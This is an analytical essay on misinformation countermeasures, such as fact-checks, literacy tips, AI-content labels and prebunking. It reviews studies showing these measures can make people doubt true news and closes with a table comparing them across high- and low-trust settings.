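Telling people to watch out for lies can make them doubt everything, which helps the operator. Levine's truth-default theory suggests how this happens. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* describes experiments in which researchers made people suspicious of a speaker. Those people became better at catching false messages but worse at recognising true ones, because they had only become more likely to answer "false", like the suspicious reader in the earlier example.

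In autumn 2022, researchers tested three common countermeasures on about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw Facebook posts that contained fact-checks, literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Each type of post had a standard version and one that the researchers had redesigned to avoid spreading distrust. Participants then rated three true claims and two false ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

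Almost all the measures lowered Americans' belief in the false claims. Fact-checks lowered it by about 0.35 points, and standard tips on spotting misinformation by about 0.14. But four of the six versions also lowered Americans' belief in the true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four of the six lowered belief in the true claims by 0.13 to 0.16 points. No effect was statistically clear in Hong Kong. Only the fact-checks in the United States clearly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, and the redesigned versions did no better than the standard ones.

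The damage was limited. Most of the measures had no effect on trust in institutions such as the media, scientists and the government, so people can doubt a true claim without thinking worse of whoever made it. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, the effects on both true and false claims had disappeared. A single reminder is therefore unlikely to create lasting cynicism, but people now see such warnings constantly, and the effect of seeing them for years is unknown.

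Other experiments have also found that countermeasures can make people doubt true information. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that the intervention made Americans more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate news about cancer. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warning Americans about deepfakes led them to disbelieve real political videos and did not help them recognise fake ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons and found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people believe it less, even when it was true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

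Whether this side effect outweighs the benefit depends on how much false news people see. *The news we use* cites an estimate that fake news may be less than 1% of the news people consume. Suppose a woman sees 1,000 stories, 10 of them false. A literacy course lowers her belief in false stories from 30% to 20% and in true ones from 70% to 67%. Her discernment rises from 40 points to 47, so the course would count as a success in a trial. Yet she believes one fewer false story and about 30 fewer true ones. The course would reduce her total mistakes only if more than about 23% of the stories she saw were false.

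An influence operation could flood a narrow topic with false news for a few days, but in a country with a free press, false news would rarely flood a person's whole news diet. Where the government controls the main outlets, much more of the news may be false or slanted, so extra suspicion does less harm and may do good. Tips that make people more suspicious of the news could therefore be a mistake in Denmark but sensible in a country with government-controlled media.

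In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people told true news from false quite well. When people were wrong, they were more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one, by 0.32 standard deviations. They especially doubted true news that didn't suit their politics. Pfänder and Altay argue that most efforts against misinformation target the wrong error, and that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news.

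Tips based on this idea would teach people to recognise reliable reporting as well as fakes. For example, people might learn to place more confidence in a story if several independent outlets report it, or if the outlet publishes corrections. If such advice raised the share of true stories the woman believes from 70% to 73% and did not change how many false ones she believes, she would believe about 30 more truths, a far larger gain than avoiding one falsehood.

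The finding depends on which stories the researchers choose. Most experiments use false stories that fact-checkers have already exposed, and these may be unusually easy to spot. In three American studies that took headlines directly from news sites as they appeared, people were too credulous rather than too sceptical. AI-written propaganda that imitates ordinary news may be more like those headlines than like the exposed stories. Advice to trust reliable outlets also assumes that reliable outlets exist and that the person giving the advice can be trusted to identify them.

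The mix of true and false examples in training also matters. *The news we use* describes an experiment by Altay and others in which people rated headlines, between 17% and 83% of them fake. Those who saw more fakes came to trust the media less, and became more confident that they could spot fakes without getting any better at it. Courses and quizzes in which half the examples are false could therefore give people a misleading picture of the news. Teachers could avoid this by using mostly true examples, but pupils would then get less practice with false ones.

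### The measures compared

The table shows what each measure relies on and how good the evidence is. "Inference" marks a cell based on reasoning rather than a trial. None of the trials took place in a Nordic country, so most results listed under high trust come from countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, where trust in strangers is nearer the middle. Nearly all the results concern false information in general, except those for AI labels and some of the tips.

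| Measure | What it relies on | Where trust is low | Where trust is high | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official warnings and rebuttals | Belief in officials | Inference: weak unless a trusted outsider repeats them | Inference: strong, except among distrustful minorities | Publicity for the false claim |
| Fact-checks | Belief in the fact-checker | Worked in Zimbabwe and South Africa through trusted or persistent messengers | Lowered false belief in the US and UK | Few people seek them out; may lower belief in true claims |
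| Labels on AI-made content | Belief in whoever applies the label | Inference: people may ignore or resent them | Lowered belief in labelled headlines in the US and UK, true or false | Doubt about accurate content |
| Accuracy prompts | Users' own judgement | Worked on average, but less well in corrupt countries | Among the larger effects in the US, UK and Australia | Little use against convincing fakes |
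| Short literacy tips | Users' own judgement | Small gains online; failed offline in India | Small gains online | Doubt about accurate content |
| Prebunking | Users' own judgement, and some belief in whoever warns them | Repeated fact-checks helped with new claims in South Africa; failed offline in India | Inference: similar, with more belief in the messenger | Doubt about accurate content |
| School courses | Trust in teachers and schools | Lasting gains in Bihar | Inference: probably useful in Finland, but untested | Governments may misuse them |
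| Notes written by users | Agreement between opposing camps | Inference: useful if the camps can agree | US users trusted notes more than plain warnings; effect on spread unclear | Late notes; fake raters |
| Chatbots that argue | Willingness to talk to an AI | Inference: may reach people who distrust officials | Lowered conspiracy belief in the US for two months | Operators can use the same method |
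| Removing accounts and banning operators | Consent to the power to remove | Inference: cuts reach, but may look like censorship | Inference: cuts reach with less resistance | Abuse by governments; operators move to other models |
| Proof of a file's origin | Trust in the maker of the device or key | Inference: helps to confirm real evidence | Mixed effects on belief in the US and UK | Doubt about unsigned files; exposure of dissidents |
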